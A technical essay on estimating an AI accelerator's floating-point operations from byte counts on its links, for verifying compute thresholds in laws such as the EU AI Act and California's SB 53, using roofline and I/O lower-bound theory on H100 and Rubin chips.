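# Estimating an AI accelerator's floating-point operations from the traffic on its links

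## What a monitor on an accelerator's links can count

An AI accelerator is a processor designed to multiply large matrices quickly, which is most of the work in training and running a neural network. This work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions, so the basic step of a matrix product, a multiplication followed by an addition, counts as two FLOPs. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Chip makers tend to write this rate as "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with the number of operations.

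Some laws on AI apply to a model once its training has used more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), and proposals for international agreements often rest on similar limits. An outside party (the verifier) then needs a way to check how many FLOPs the party running the accelerators (the operator) has used. One idea is to put a monitor on the links that carry data into and out of each accelerator. The monitor can count bytes but has no access to the arithmetic, which happens inside a sealed package, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how closely the bytes track the operations.

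### The package and its links

In the large-server version of NVIDIA's H100, for example, the compute chip has 132 streaming multiprocessors, small processors that work in parallel (NVIDIA, 2022). Each one contains four tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, and 256 KB of fast memory for the data in use. All 132 share a 50 MB cache. Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with a total capacity of 80 GB, sit next to the compute chip in the same package. The HBM holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and any intermediate results the program needs to keep.

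Two kinds of link leave the package. PCIe, a general-purpose connection, runs to the host CPU and network cards at 64 GB/s in each direction. NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, runs to other accelerators at 900 GB/s in both directions combined. Data for a distant machine normally goes over PCIe to a network card, then into the data centre's network. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes these connections in a rack of the generation after the H100. NVLink goes to switches inside the rack, the network cards connect to a back-end network that joins racks together, and a separate front-end network handles the internet and stored files such as snapshots of the weights.

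The table compares the H100 with the Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA describes as in full production in 2026. The H100 figures come from NVIDIA's specification sheet. BF16 is a 16-bit number format common in training. The last two rows are ratios of figures in the rows above them.

| | H100 (SXM) | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate in BF16 | 989 TFLOP/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s |
| Peak rate in the fastest training format | 1,979 TFLOP/s (8-bit) | 35,000 TFLOP/s (4-bit) |
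| HBM capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions | 900 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s |
| Link to the host CPU, both directions | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 1,800 GB/s, shared by two GPUs |
| Network, both directions | through PCIe | 450 GB/s |
| BF16 peak per byte of HBM bandwidth | 295 FLOPs | 208 FLOPs |
| BF16 peak per byte of NVLink bandwidth | about 1,100 FLOPs | about 1,330 FLOPs |

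All the peak rates in the table are for dense arithmetic. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16, twice the number in the table, because it assumes "sparsity", a feature that skips half of the multiplications when the weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern. Some sources, including NVIDIA's 2022 announcement and Petrie and Aarne's estimates, give HBM bandwidth as a round 3 TB/s.

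The layout determines which flows a monitor on the links can count. Training data from storage crosses a link, as do weights when the program loads or saves them, and the partial results that accelerators exchange when they work on one model together. Instructions from the CPU also cross a link, but they use very little bandwidth. Petrie and Aarne guess that an accelerator might run 10 kernels (the programs that the CPU launches on it) a second, and that a kilobyte is enough to describe each one.

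Traffic between the HBM and the compute chip never reaches a link, and neither does cache traffic. This hidden traffic can be very large. Filling an H100's 80 GB of memory over PCIe takes at least 1.25 seconds, but the compute chip can then read all of it about 42 times per second.

What a monitor counts also depends on where it sits. A monitor in the network card counts traffic between servers but misses NVLink entirely. On an H100, that leaves 900 GB/s uncounted. In the current NVIDIA rack, it misses everything that passes among 72 GPUs, which NVLink joins so closely that they "behave as a single accelerator", according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The most generous assumption is a monitor on every connection that leaves the package. Here, "link traffic" means the bytes such a monitor would count, in both directions, over a given time.

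The best-developed design for a device in this position is the guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). This small, open-source processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, in a tamper-proof enclosure that also contains the chip's memory. It would check compliance with agreed rules locally and sign statements such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", so that the operator need not reveal anything else about the work. Besides link traffic, Petrie and Aarne consider giving the processor access to the HBM, the kernels, the power draw and the chip's performance counters (registers that count events inside it). To count a single accelerator's FLOPs, they suggest reading the counters, scanning the kernels' code or approximating from the power draw, and they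 leave room for other methods. They value network traffic for what it reveals about the overall computation and about how the accelerators are connected.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise treat devices that tap the traffic between chips as one of six layers of verification. They see a practical advantage in these devices because some versions could be added to existing hardware whose built-in security nobody trusts. But they list analyzing the tapped data as an open research problem, even when the tap captures the contents of the traffic and the kernels, which together provide much more information than a byte count alone.

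### Why anyone wants the number

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the first American threshold by requiring companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk. A provider can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the AI Office, the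 EU's supervisor for these models, was due to gain full enforcement powers in August 2026.

California kept the American compute threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The act took effect at the start of 2026. It covers broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, so the threshold may not last.

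Both laws count operations over the life of a model. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and the EU's guidance includes the generation of synthetic training data. A monitor on one accelerator can therefore supply only one of the many counts that make up the total, and adding them up also requires knowing which chips worked on which model.

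International agreements would rely more on the count, because the parties would have less reason to believe one another. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review eight proposals and find that they largely rely on controlling hardware. An agreement can set a compute threshold in either total FLOPs or FLOP/s. A limit on FLOP/s restricts how much hardware someone holds, so a verifier can check it by counting chips and reading their specifications, whereas checking a limit on total FLOPs requires knowing what the chips did.

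### Chips, time, peak rate and utilisation

Nobody needs a link monitor to get a rough figure. The ordinary method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × t × P × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOPs, N the number of chips, t the time in seconds, P the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved. This is the hardware-based method in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers may instead use the model's architecture to add up the operations that training requires. Either estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

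A verifier can get three of the four numbers without much help. Purchase records and inspections give N, a calendar gives t, and the manufacturer publishes P. The operator knows the fourth, utilisation, from the training logs, but the verifier has to rely on what the operator reports.

Suppose an operator trains one model on 16,000 H100s for 180 days in BF16. At peak throughput, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Training runs for language models commonly achieve between 20% and 60% of peak, which puts the true total anywhere from 4.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶. The run crosses California's threshold only if utilisation is above about 41%. Assuming 40% would not satisfy the EU's margin either, because the estimate would be double the true figure if utilisation were 20% and a third too low if it were 60%. Link traffic is therefore useful here only if it narrows the range of possible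 utilisation.

Setting U to 1 gives the trivial upper bound, which is P × t for a single chip. No chip can exceed its peak rate, so the bound holds whatever the traffic, even when there is none. For an H100 in BF16, it is 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs a day.

This bound depends on the number format, because P does. The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on BF16, and Rubin is almost nine times as fast in its 4-bit training format as in BF16. A verifier who cannot tell which format the operator used has to assume the fastest. A 100-megawatt data centre built to NVIDIA's design, with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, would reach 10²⁶ FLOPs in a little over seven days at its BF16 peak, but in about 20 hours at its peak in the 4-bit format.

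Utilisation also has two meanings, because it can be based on model FLOPs or hardware FLOPs. *Model FLOPs* are the operations that the algorithm requires. *Hardware FLOPs* are the operations that the chip executes, including padding (filler that rounds a matrix up to a convenient size) and recomputation. Recomputation is a standard way to save memory. The program discards intermediate results from the forward pass, in which the model processes its input, and calculates them again during the backward pass, which works out the corrections to the weights. The forward pass makes up about a third of the model FLOPs in training, so repeating all of it raises the hardware FLOPs by about a third.

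Developers usually publish model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the number of model FLOPs per second divided by the chip's peak rate. A counter on the chip would register hardware FLOPs instead. SB 53's phrase "a quantity of computing power" does not obviously specify whether the law means model or hardware FLOPs. In a run with full recomputation, a verifier who confuses the two can be off by 33%, which exceeds the EU's margin even without any measurement error.

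Operators can also misreport what their chips were used for. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who reports that 80% of a data centre serves users and 20% trains models, when the whole site is being used for one training run. Even a perfect count of each chip's FLOPs would not be enough to detect this, since both kinds of work use the same tensor cores. The flexHEG proposal addresses this with a log that travels with the data between accelerators.

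### From bytes to operations

A verifier could want three things from a monitor. An *upper bound* is a number that the true count cannot exceed, which an operator needs to show that a run stayed under a threshold. A *lower bound* is a number that the true count cannot fall below, which a verifier needs to prove a breach. A *point estimate* is a best guess with some error, as in the EU's guidance. A method can be good for one of these and useless for the others. The trivial upper bound, for example, is perfectly reliable but cannot help prove a violation.

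*Arithmetic intensity* is the number of operations performed per byte moved across a specified boundary. Engineers usually measure it at the HBM. An H100 in BF16 must perform at least 295 FLOPs for each byte it reads from or writes to the HBM to keep its tensor cores running at full speed. With fewer, the tensor cores wait for data. If I is the same ratio measured at the edge of the package, in FLOPs per link byte, and B is the link traffic in bytes, then the number of operations performed is F = I × B.

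The equation is only a definition, because calculating I requires knowing F. It becomes useful when a verifier has an independent reason to believe that I lies in a certain range. B alone doesn't provide one. An accelerator that copies data from one link to another performs no floating-point operations however many bytes it moves, so traffic alone gives a lower bound of zero. An H100 running at its BF16 peak with PCIe and NVLink both full performs about 960 FLOPs per link byte, and at that compute rate the ratio rises as link traffic falls.

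If a verifier can show that the workload never exceeds some ceiling on I, the traffic does give an upper bound:

F ≤ min(P × t, I_max × B)

The second term is smaller than the first, and so helps, only when the average traffic B/t is below P/I_max. If I_max is 10,000 FLOPs per link byte, counting bytes improves on multiplying the peak rate by the time only when an H100 in BF16 averages less than about 99 GB/s on its links, roughly a tenth of their capacity.

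## A matrix product too large for the accelerator's memory

Multiplying two matrices too large for the package's memory is the most favourable case for a monitor on the links. The chip cannot hold all the data at once, so it has to fetch parts of the matrices more than once, and every fetch crosses a link. Computer scientists have worked out the minimum traffic that such a product can cause, which gives I_max, the maximum FLOPs per link byte.

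### The roofline model

Performance engineers usually work in the other direction. They know what a program computes and how much data it moves, and they want to know how fast it can run. Their standard tool is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009) introduced in *Roofline*:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, intensity × bandwidth)

On a graph of attainable rate against intensity, the line slopes upward until it reaches the peak rate, then stays flat. The corner is the ridge point, where intensity equals the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. A program with lower intensity spends part of its time waiting for data, while one with higher intensity is limited by the arithmetic units. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same model to neural networks on a small NVIDIA device and gives dense matrix multiplication as a typical high-intensity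 workload, because it uses each piece of data many times.

Williams and colleagues measured intensity between the caches and main memory. The four computers they tested had ridge points between 0.33 and 6.7 FLOPs per byte, whereas the H100's ridge point at the HBM is 295. Williams and colleagues also suggest applying the model to other kinds of traffic, including input and output. With both directions counted, the H100's ridge point is about 1,100 FLOPs per byte at NVLink and 7,700 at PCIe.

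A program that gets all its data over PCIe therefore has to perform at least 7,700 FLOPs per byte to keep the tensor cores at their BF16 peak, and it can perform far more. If the monitor measures an average of 50 GB/s, the chip could be performing 50 TFLOP/s, about 5% of its peak, at an intensity of 1,000 FLOPs per byte, or running at its peak at an intensity of 20,000. The monitor records the same traffic in both cases, so the verifier still needs an upper limit on intensity.

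That maximum could come from the traffic that no program can avoid. If the inputs start outside the package and the results have to leave it, each element must cross a link at least once. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ FLOPs and involves 3*n*² elements, or 6*n*² bytes in a 16-bit format, so its intensity at the links cannot exceed *n*/3 FLOPs per byte. For matrices with 16,384 rows, the limit is about 5,500 FLOPs per byte, too low for the accelerator to run at full speed over PCIe.

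But this limit rises without bound as the matrices grow, and at a million rows it is 333,000 FLOPs per byte. A ceiling that holds for all large matrices has to come from the limited memory inside the package.

### The red-blue pebble game

*I/O Complexity* (Hong and Kung, 1981) models a computation as a game on a graph to calculate how memory size limits the reuse of data. Each point is an input or the result of one operation, and arrows run from each value to the operations that use it. A red pebble on a point means that its value is in a small, fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in a large, slow one. The fast memory has room for *S* values, so the player has *S* red pebbles and unlimited blue ones.

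The game starts with a blue pebble on every input and ends with a blue pebble on every output. The player has four moves:

- Load a value by placing a red pebble on a point that has a blue one.
- Store a value by placing a blue pebble on a point that has a red one.
- Compute a value by placing a red pebble on a point, provided that every point with an arrow into it has a red pebble.
- Delete a value by removing a pebble of either colour.

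Only loads and stores count as traffic, and the aim is to finish with as few of them as possible. Researchers usually apply the game to a cache and the main memory behind it. For a monitor on the links, the fast memory is all the memory inside the package, nearly all of it HBM, and the slow memory is everything outside.

The sum *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ shows how memory affects traffic. A player with four red pebbles loads *x*₁ and *y*₁, computes their product and deletes the inputs. The player then loads *x*₂ and *y*₂, computes the second product, deletes those inputs, adds the products and stores the sum. This takes four loads and one store.

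With only three red pebbles, the player has no room to compute the second product while the first is still in fast memory. The player has to store the first product and load it again later, which raises the traffic from five transfers to seven, although the arithmetic is the same in both games.

Finding the way to play with the fewest loads and stores is impractical on a large graph, so Hong and Kung prove a lower bound that holds for every player. They cut a complete game into consecutive stretches, each with exactly *S* loads and stores, except that the last may have fewer. When a stretch begins, the fast memory contains at most *S* values, and the player can load at most *S* more before it ends. Everything computed in that stretch must therefore come from at most 2*S* values. By similar reasoning, the player can pass on at most 2*S* results from the stretch.

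The next step is to find the largest number of operations that one stretch can contain under both limits. Dividing the total number of operations by this maximum gives the minimum number of stretches, and every stretch except the last contains *S* transfers.

In an ordinary matrix product, the number of multiplications in a stretch can be at most proportional to *S*^(3/2). Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes *mnk* multiplications, so the traffic must be at least proportional to *mnk*/√*S*. Quadrupling the memory can halve the traffic but cannot reduce it much further.

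The same method gives very different limits for other algorithms. For the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, the number of operations per transfer can grow only with the logarithm of *S*. For multiplying a matrix by a vector, it can grow in proportion to *S* if the chip generates the matrix elements as it needs them. A verifier therefore has to know which algorithm the chip is running before choosing a limit.

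### Getting an exact constant

Hong and Kung's result describes how traffic grows but leaves out the constant, so a verifier cannot use it to calculate FLOPs. Irony, Toledo and Tiskin supplied a constant of about 0.35 in 2004, making the leading term of the minimum traffic 0.35*mnk*/√*S*. Dongarra and colleagues raised the constant to 1.84 in 2008. *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (Smith, Lowery and colleagues, 2017) raised it to 2 and showed that existing algorithms come close enough to the bound to rule out a higher constant.

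Their proof starts with a program that multiplies matrices *X* and *Y* and adds the result to a matrix *Z*. They show that such a program can be rewritten, without adding reads, so that each step is a multiply-add, which multiplies one element of *X* by one element of *Y* and immediately adds the product to an element of *Z*.

This lets us treat the problem as geometry. Each multiply-add has three indices: the row of *X*, the column of *Y*, and the position along that row and column. It can be pictured as a unit cube at those coordinates inside a large block. The shadows that a group of cubes casts on three adjoining walls of the block correspond to the elements of *X*, *Y* and *Z* that the group needs. Loomis and Whitney proved in 1949 that if the shadows have areas *a*, *b* and *c*, the group contains at most √(*abc*) cubes.

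Smith and colleagues then cut the program into segments with *R* reads each. A segment can use the *S* elements that were in memory when it began and the *R* elements it reads, which makes *S* + *R* in total. These allow the most multiply-adds when they are split equally among the three matrices, so a segment can perform at most

((*S* + *R*)/3)^(3/2) multiply-adds.

Earlier proofs had set the length of a segment equal to the size of the memory. Smith and colleagues let *R* vary and found that *R* = 2*S* gives the strongest bound for large products. A segment then performs at most *S*^(3/2) multiply-adds for its 2*S* reads. Since the whole product takes *mnk* multiply-adds and the last segment may be incomplete,

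reads ≥ 2*S* × (*mnk*/*S*^(3/2) − 1) = 2*mnk*/√*S* − 2*S*.

This version counts only reads, and it applies when the program adds the product to an existing matrix. A monitor on the links counts traffic in both directions, and a plain product has no existing matrix to read. For that case, Smith and colleagues prove a slightly different bound on the total traffic *Q*, measured in elements:

*Q* ≥ 2*mnk*/√*S* − 3*S*

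The subtracted term is larger because some results may still be in memory at the end and never cross a link. If all the results must leave memory, the term goes back to 2*S*.

The product takes 2*mnk* FLOPs. Rearranging the inequality turns a minimum for traffic into a maximum for computation:

FLOPs ≤ √*S* × (*Q* + 3*S*)

Every additional element that crosses a link allows at most √*S* more FLOPs. The 3*S* term is an allowance that does not depend on the traffic.

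### The bound on an H100

An H100's 80 GB of HBM can hold 40 billion elements of two bytes each, so √*S* is 200,000. The caches and other memory on the compute chip add only about 0.1% to *S*. The ceiling is therefore 200,000 FLOPs per element, or 100,000 FLOPs per link byte.

With a full PCIe connection, at 128 GB/s in both directions combined, this bound is about 13 times the H100's BF16 peak. With a full NVLink connection, it is about 91 times the peak. For a long product, the bound improves on the trivial upper bound only when average traffic on all the links is below about 9.9 GB/s, which is about 8% of PCIe's capacity or 1% of NVLink's.

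The fixed allowance is 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or about 24 seconds of computation at peak with no traffic. With the 2*S* version of the bound, it would be about 16 seconds. Both figures are generous, because the largest square product that fits entirely in the memory, including both inputs and the result, uses matrices of about 115,000 rows and takes only about three seconds at peak.

The 24-second allowance hardly matters for a single product that runs all day. But a verifier who wants a separate figure for each minute has to grant it every minute, because the memory may already be full when the minute begins. The chip could then run at up to 40% of its peak without the bound requiring any traffic.

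This problem disappears if the memory starts empty. *Red-Blue Pebbling Revisited* (Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues, 2019) proves that, when each matrix is too large for the memory, the traffic must be at least 2*mnk*/√*S* + *mn*. The extra *mn* is the traffic from sending out the finished matrix. A verifier who could make the operator clear the memory before a declared product would therefore need no allowance.

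Suppose an H100 multiplies two matrices, each with a million rows and a million columns. Each matrix takes up 2 TB, and the product requires 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which takes about 34 minutes at peak speed. The method that moves the least data over the links keeps one square tile of the result in memory until it is finished. The tile can be about 200,000 elements on each side, leaving just enough room to bring in the inputs a little at a time.

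There are about 25 tiles, and each requires a 0.4 TB strip of the first matrix and a 0.4 TB strip of the second. In all, the chip reads about 20 TB and writes 2 TB. A verifier who applies Smith and colleagues' formula to those 22 TB gets an upper bound of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 11% above the true number.

That is a good result for a device that only counts bytes, but it may not be useful. If the chip ran at its peak for the whole 34 minutes, the trivial upper bound would already be exactly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. If it ran at half its peak, the product would take 67 minutes and the trivial bound would be 4 × 10¹⁸, so measuring the traffic would cut the verifier's upper bound almost in half.

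The upper bound is close to the true number only if the program also keeps its traffic near the minimum, and its author may have no reason to do that. With tiles half as wide, the same product moves about 42 TB, and the upper bound rises to 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, more than twice the true number. The extra traffic need not slow the product down, because at full speed PCIe can carry about 13 times the minimum traffic in the same time, and NVLink about 91 times.

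Existing software shows the same pattern. Smith and colleagues find that Goto's algorithm, which widely used CPU matrix libraries rely on, is close to optimal in its traffic into one level of cache but far from optimal in its traffic between main memory and the next level out. They explain that the excess does not matter because main memory has enough bandwidth for it.

Kwasniewski and colleagues compare methods of dividing a matrix product among many processors, and find that a leading method can move up to 1.73 times as much data as theirs for the same number of multiplications. Traffic is therefore a poor basis for a point estimate, even if the verifier knows that the chip is multiplying matrices but not how large they are.

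A better proof would not lower the ceiling much. For a single processor, Kwasniewski and colleagues describe a schedule whose traffic is at most √*S*/(√(*S* + 1) − 1) times their lower bound. With a memory as large as the H100's, the excess is about 0.0005%. An operator trying to maximize FLOPs per link byte could, in principle, come very close to 100,000.

### Newer chips and smaller numbers

The ceiling rises with the square root of the memory. Rubin has 3.6 times as much HBM as the H100, so in BF16 it can perform up to 1.9 times as many FLOPs per link byte. The table shows the calculation for both chips in BF16 and in their fastest training formats, assuming that all three matrices use the format at the top of the column.

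| | H100, BF16 | H100, 8-bit | Rubin, BF16 | Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements that fit in HBM | 40 billion | 80 billion | 144 billion | 576 billion |
| Maximum FLOPs per link byte | 100,000 | 283,000 | 190,000 | 1,520,000 |
| Average traffic below which the bound helps | 9.9 GB/s | 7.0 GB/s | 21 GB/s | 23 GB/s |
| Fixed allowance, as time at peak | 24 s | 34 s | 41 s | 37 s |

The bound is useful over a smaller share of NVLink's bandwidth on Rubin (less than 1%) than on the H100 (1.1%). The traffic rate below which the bound helps, given in the third row, rises from 9.9 GB/s on the H100 to 21 GB/s on Rubin because the BF16 peak has grown faster than the square root of the memory, but NVLink's bandwidth has grown by a larger factor than this threshold. The verifier also has to accept almost twice as many possible FLOPs for each byte on Rubin.

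The number format affects the ceiling more than the extra memory does. The theorem is stated in elements, but the monitor measures bytes. Smaller elements raise the ceiling because more of them fit in the memory and more of them cross the link per byte. On Rubin, going from 16-bit to 4-bit elements raises the ceiling eightfold.

Knowing the arithmetic format would not fully solve this, because a program can store and send numbers in 4 bits, then expand them to 16 bits just before multiplying them. Partial sums usually need more than 4 bits, but a cautious verifier who cannot inspect the memory would have to assume the smallest format throughout. For a Rubin GPU working at its BF16 peak, the bound would then be useful only when link traffic is below about 2.6 GB/s.

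### What the theorem assumes

The bound applies to the classical way of multiplying matrices, which performs all *mnk* multiplications. Strassen's algorithm, published in 1969, needs only seven multiplications instead of eight for a pair of 2 × 2 matrices. Applying the same trick to ever smaller blocks of a large matrix reduces the work from about *n*³ operations to about *n*^2.81. Ballard, Demmel and colleagues (2011), in *Graph Expansion and Communication Costs of Fast Matrix Multiplication*, prove that the traffic for this algorithm must be at least proportional to

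(*n*/√*S*)^2.81 × *S*.

Dividing the operations by this traffic gives a ceiling that grows with about *S*^0.40, compared with *S*^0.50 for the classical method. The proof does not give the constant factor, but if we ignore it, the H100's ceiling would be about 19,000 FLOPs per element, roughly a tenth of the classical figure. A chip running Strassen's algorithm should therefore perform fewer FLOPs per byte, so using the algorithm is unlikely, on its own, to invalidate an upper bound on the operations the chip executes.

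It is difficult to decide how to count the FLOPs, because Strassen's algorithm produces the same matrix with less arithmetic and less traffic than the classical method. For the million-row product on an H100, it would reduce traffic by a factor of about 1.4, again ignoring constants. If the operator used Strassen's algorithm but a regulator counted the classical 2*n*³ FLOPs, the bound from link traffic could be too low.

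This may be a small problem in practice, since Kwasniewski and colleagues report that Strassen-like methods are usually slower. Programs can also use Strassen's method on large blocks and the classical one on small blocks. *The I/O complexity of hybrid algorithms for square matrix multiplication* (2019) gives lower bounds on traffic for a broad class of these hybrids.

A more basic limitation is that the bound applies to model FLOPs but not to hardware FLOPs. Smith and colleagues assume that a program never performs the same computation twice, because a second copy of a result adds nothing to the product. But a chip can repeat a multiplication any number of times without fetching new data.

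Other computations need their own theorems. Ballard, Demmel and colleagues (2009), in *Minimizing Communication in Linear Algebra*, extend the argument to most standard methods for solving systems of equations and factorising matrices. Their general result requires at least *G*/(8√*S*) − *S* transfers for *G* multiplications. If each multiplication comes with one addition, this gives

FLOPs ≤ 16√*S* × (*Q* + *S*).

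On an H100 in BF16, the ceiling would be 1.6 million FLOPs per link byte, 16 times higher than for a single matrix product. The bound would then be useful only when link traffic is below about 0.6 GB/s. Ballard and colleagues note that analyzing a particular problem more closely can sometimes strengthen the bound by up to a factor of eight. A verifier who is unsure which of these methods the chip is running has to use the weaker bound.

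Neural networks perform many matrix products, and the bound for one product does not automatically apply to a sequence of them, though in some cases it nearly does. In *Minimizing Communication in Linear Algebra*, Ballard and colleagues consider a program that computes successive powers of a large matrix and sends out only the last. The minimum traffic still grows roughly in proportion to the number of multiplications, even though the intermediate matrices do not have to leave the fast memory.

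In another example, a program multiplies one matrix by *t* others, all of which the chip can derive from a single stored matrix by taking roots of its elements. Once a pair of elements is in memory, the chip can use it in all *t* products. Interleaving the products can therefore reduce traffic by a factor proportional to √*t* compared with computing them one after another. With a hundred products, this could raise the number of FLOPs per byte about tenfold.

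*The Impact of Partial Computations on the Red-Blue Pebble Game* (2025) notes growing interest in using the pebble game to find bounds for important neural network operations. However, separate bounds for each operation are not enough for a monitor on the links if data can stay in the package from one operation to the next.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs start outside the package, except for any that the fixed allowance covers. Ballard and colleagues test this assumption with two matrices whose elements come from simple formulas, such as 1/(*i* + *j*) for the element in row *i* and column *j*. Their program multiplies the matrices and outputs only one number, the sum of the squares of the product's elements.

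If the chip calculates each input element once and stores it, the elements still take up limited memory, and for large matrices the lower bound on traffic keeps most of its value. If the chip instead recalculates each element every time it uses it, the lower bound falls to zero, however large the matrices are.

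## A computation that stays inside the package

Recalculating matrix elements from a formula is one way to do arithmetic without traffic. An even simpler way is to load a matrix that fits in the HBM and multiply by it repeatedly. A square matrix *A* with 65,536 rows takes up 8.6 GB in BF16. The program loads *A* over the links, calculates *A*², multiplies the result by *A* to get *A*³, and continues for as long as the operator likes. It needs room for *A*, the latest power and the one it is calculating, about 26 GB of an H100's 80 GB. At the end it sends out the last power, another 8.6 GB.

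Each product requires 2 × 65,536³, or 5.6 × 10¹⁴, FLOPs, which takes 0.57 seconds at the BF16 peak. In a day the chip can therefore compute about 152,000 products and perform 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is the trivial upper bound. A monitor on the links counts 17.2 GB over that day. The ratio is about 5 × 10⁹ FLOPs per link byte, 50,000 times the ceiling for a single large product.

The ratio of FLOPs to bytes of link traffic can exceed 5 × 10⁹. After *r* products of *n* × *n* matrices, the chip has performed 2*rn*³ FLOPs for 4*n*² bytes, a ratio of *rn*/2, which grows with *r* as the program runs.

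| Running time at peak | Products | FLOPs | FLOPs per link byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 seconds | 1 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 33,000 |
| 1 minute | 105 | 5.9 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 million |
| 1 hour | 6,300 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 210 million |
| 1 day | 152,000 | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 billion |
| 30 days | 4.6 million | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 150 billion |

Some practical details change these numbers slightly. The powers of most matrices soon become too large or too small for BF16, but the program can rescale each one, which adds less than 0.001% to the arithmetic. If the CPU has to launch every product separately, the launches add about 0.15 GB a day at the kilobyte per launch that Petrie and Aarne assume, which is less than 1% of the traffic. A real program would also run somewhat below the peak rate, but an observer could not tell how far below from the link traffic.

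Few operators need to compute the 152,000th power of a matrix, but training a model small enough for one accelerator has the same structure. The weights stay in the HBM, and the chip reuses them for every batch of data.

### Why the matrix bound allows this

For this matrix on an H100, the lower bound on traffic that Smith and colleagues proved, 2*n*³/√*S* − 3*S* elements, is 2.8 billion minus 120 billion. This is negative, so the theorem doesn't rule out computing the product with no traffic. The 3*S* term is large enough to cancel the first term for 24 seconds of work at peak speed, and each product takes only 0.57 seconds.

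Ballard and colleagues show that when a program finishes each operation before starting the next, the traffic for the whole sequence is at least the sum of the separate minimums, minus 2*S* for each handover from one operation to the next. Here the minimums for all 152,000 products are negative, so the combined minimum is negative too and is no more useful.

A verifier might instead treat the whole day's work as a single product. The 17.2 GB of traffic would then give an upper bound of 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The chip exceeds that bound during the 46th product, after about 26 seconds, and by the end of the day it has performed 3,300 times as many FLOPs as the bound allows.

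The proof breaks down because it assumes that every value in use was either in memory at the start of a stretch or loaded during it. The intermediate powers were neither. The chip computes *A*³ in its own memory, uses it to compute *A*⁴ and then deletes it, all without a load or a store.

*Communication Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Programs That Reference Arrays* (Christ, Demmel and colleagues, 2013) extends the geometric argument from matrix products to a very large class of programs built from nested loops, on the explicit condition that no array element is both created and discarded inside the fast memory. In one example that breaks this condition, a program multiplies matrices but immediately overwrites most of the results, keeping only a running total of their seventh powers. Its traffic can fall from about *n*³/√*S* to about *n*³/*S* (plus *n*² in both cases), so the operations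 per element moved can grow with *S* instead of √*S*.

For matrix powers, they work around the problem by making the program write out every intermediate power, calculating the minimum traffic for this modified program, and then subtracting the writes they added. For the *k*th power, this leaves a minimum roughly proportional to

*kn*³/√*S* − *kn*².

When *n* is much larger than √*S*, the first term dominates and traffic must grow with the arithmetic, as Ballard and colleagues also found for large matrices. When *n* is below √*S*, the matrix fits in memory and the bound drops to zero. On an H100, √*S* is 200,000, about three times the number of rows in the example.

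Christ and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on memory size, so it still works for small problems. For a single matrix product, the number of multiplications cannot exceed (*Q* + *R*)^(3/2), where *Q* is the traffic in elements and *R* is the number of inputs already in memory at the start plus the number of outputs left there at the end. If the memory starts and ends empty, 17.2 GB of traffic allows at most 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, 2.8 times what one product of this size needs. This is a reasonable upper bound for one product, but repeated multiplication with the resident matrix exceeds it during the third product.

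The program with the resident matrix runs at the chip's peak on 17.2 GB of traffic, and any upper bound that holds for all programs has to allow for it. A better theorem therefore can't close the gap.

### Traffic without arithmetic

Traffic doesn't give a useful lower bound on FLOPs either. STREAM, a benchmark of memory bandwidth, includes a program that only copies one array into another. The University of Virginia's page on the benchmark lists this program at 16 bytes and zero FLOPs per step. The other three programs do some arithmetic, but at most one FLOP for every 12 bytes.

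A program that only forwarded data could move 89 petabytes a day across an H100's links if it kept both PCIe and NVLink full.

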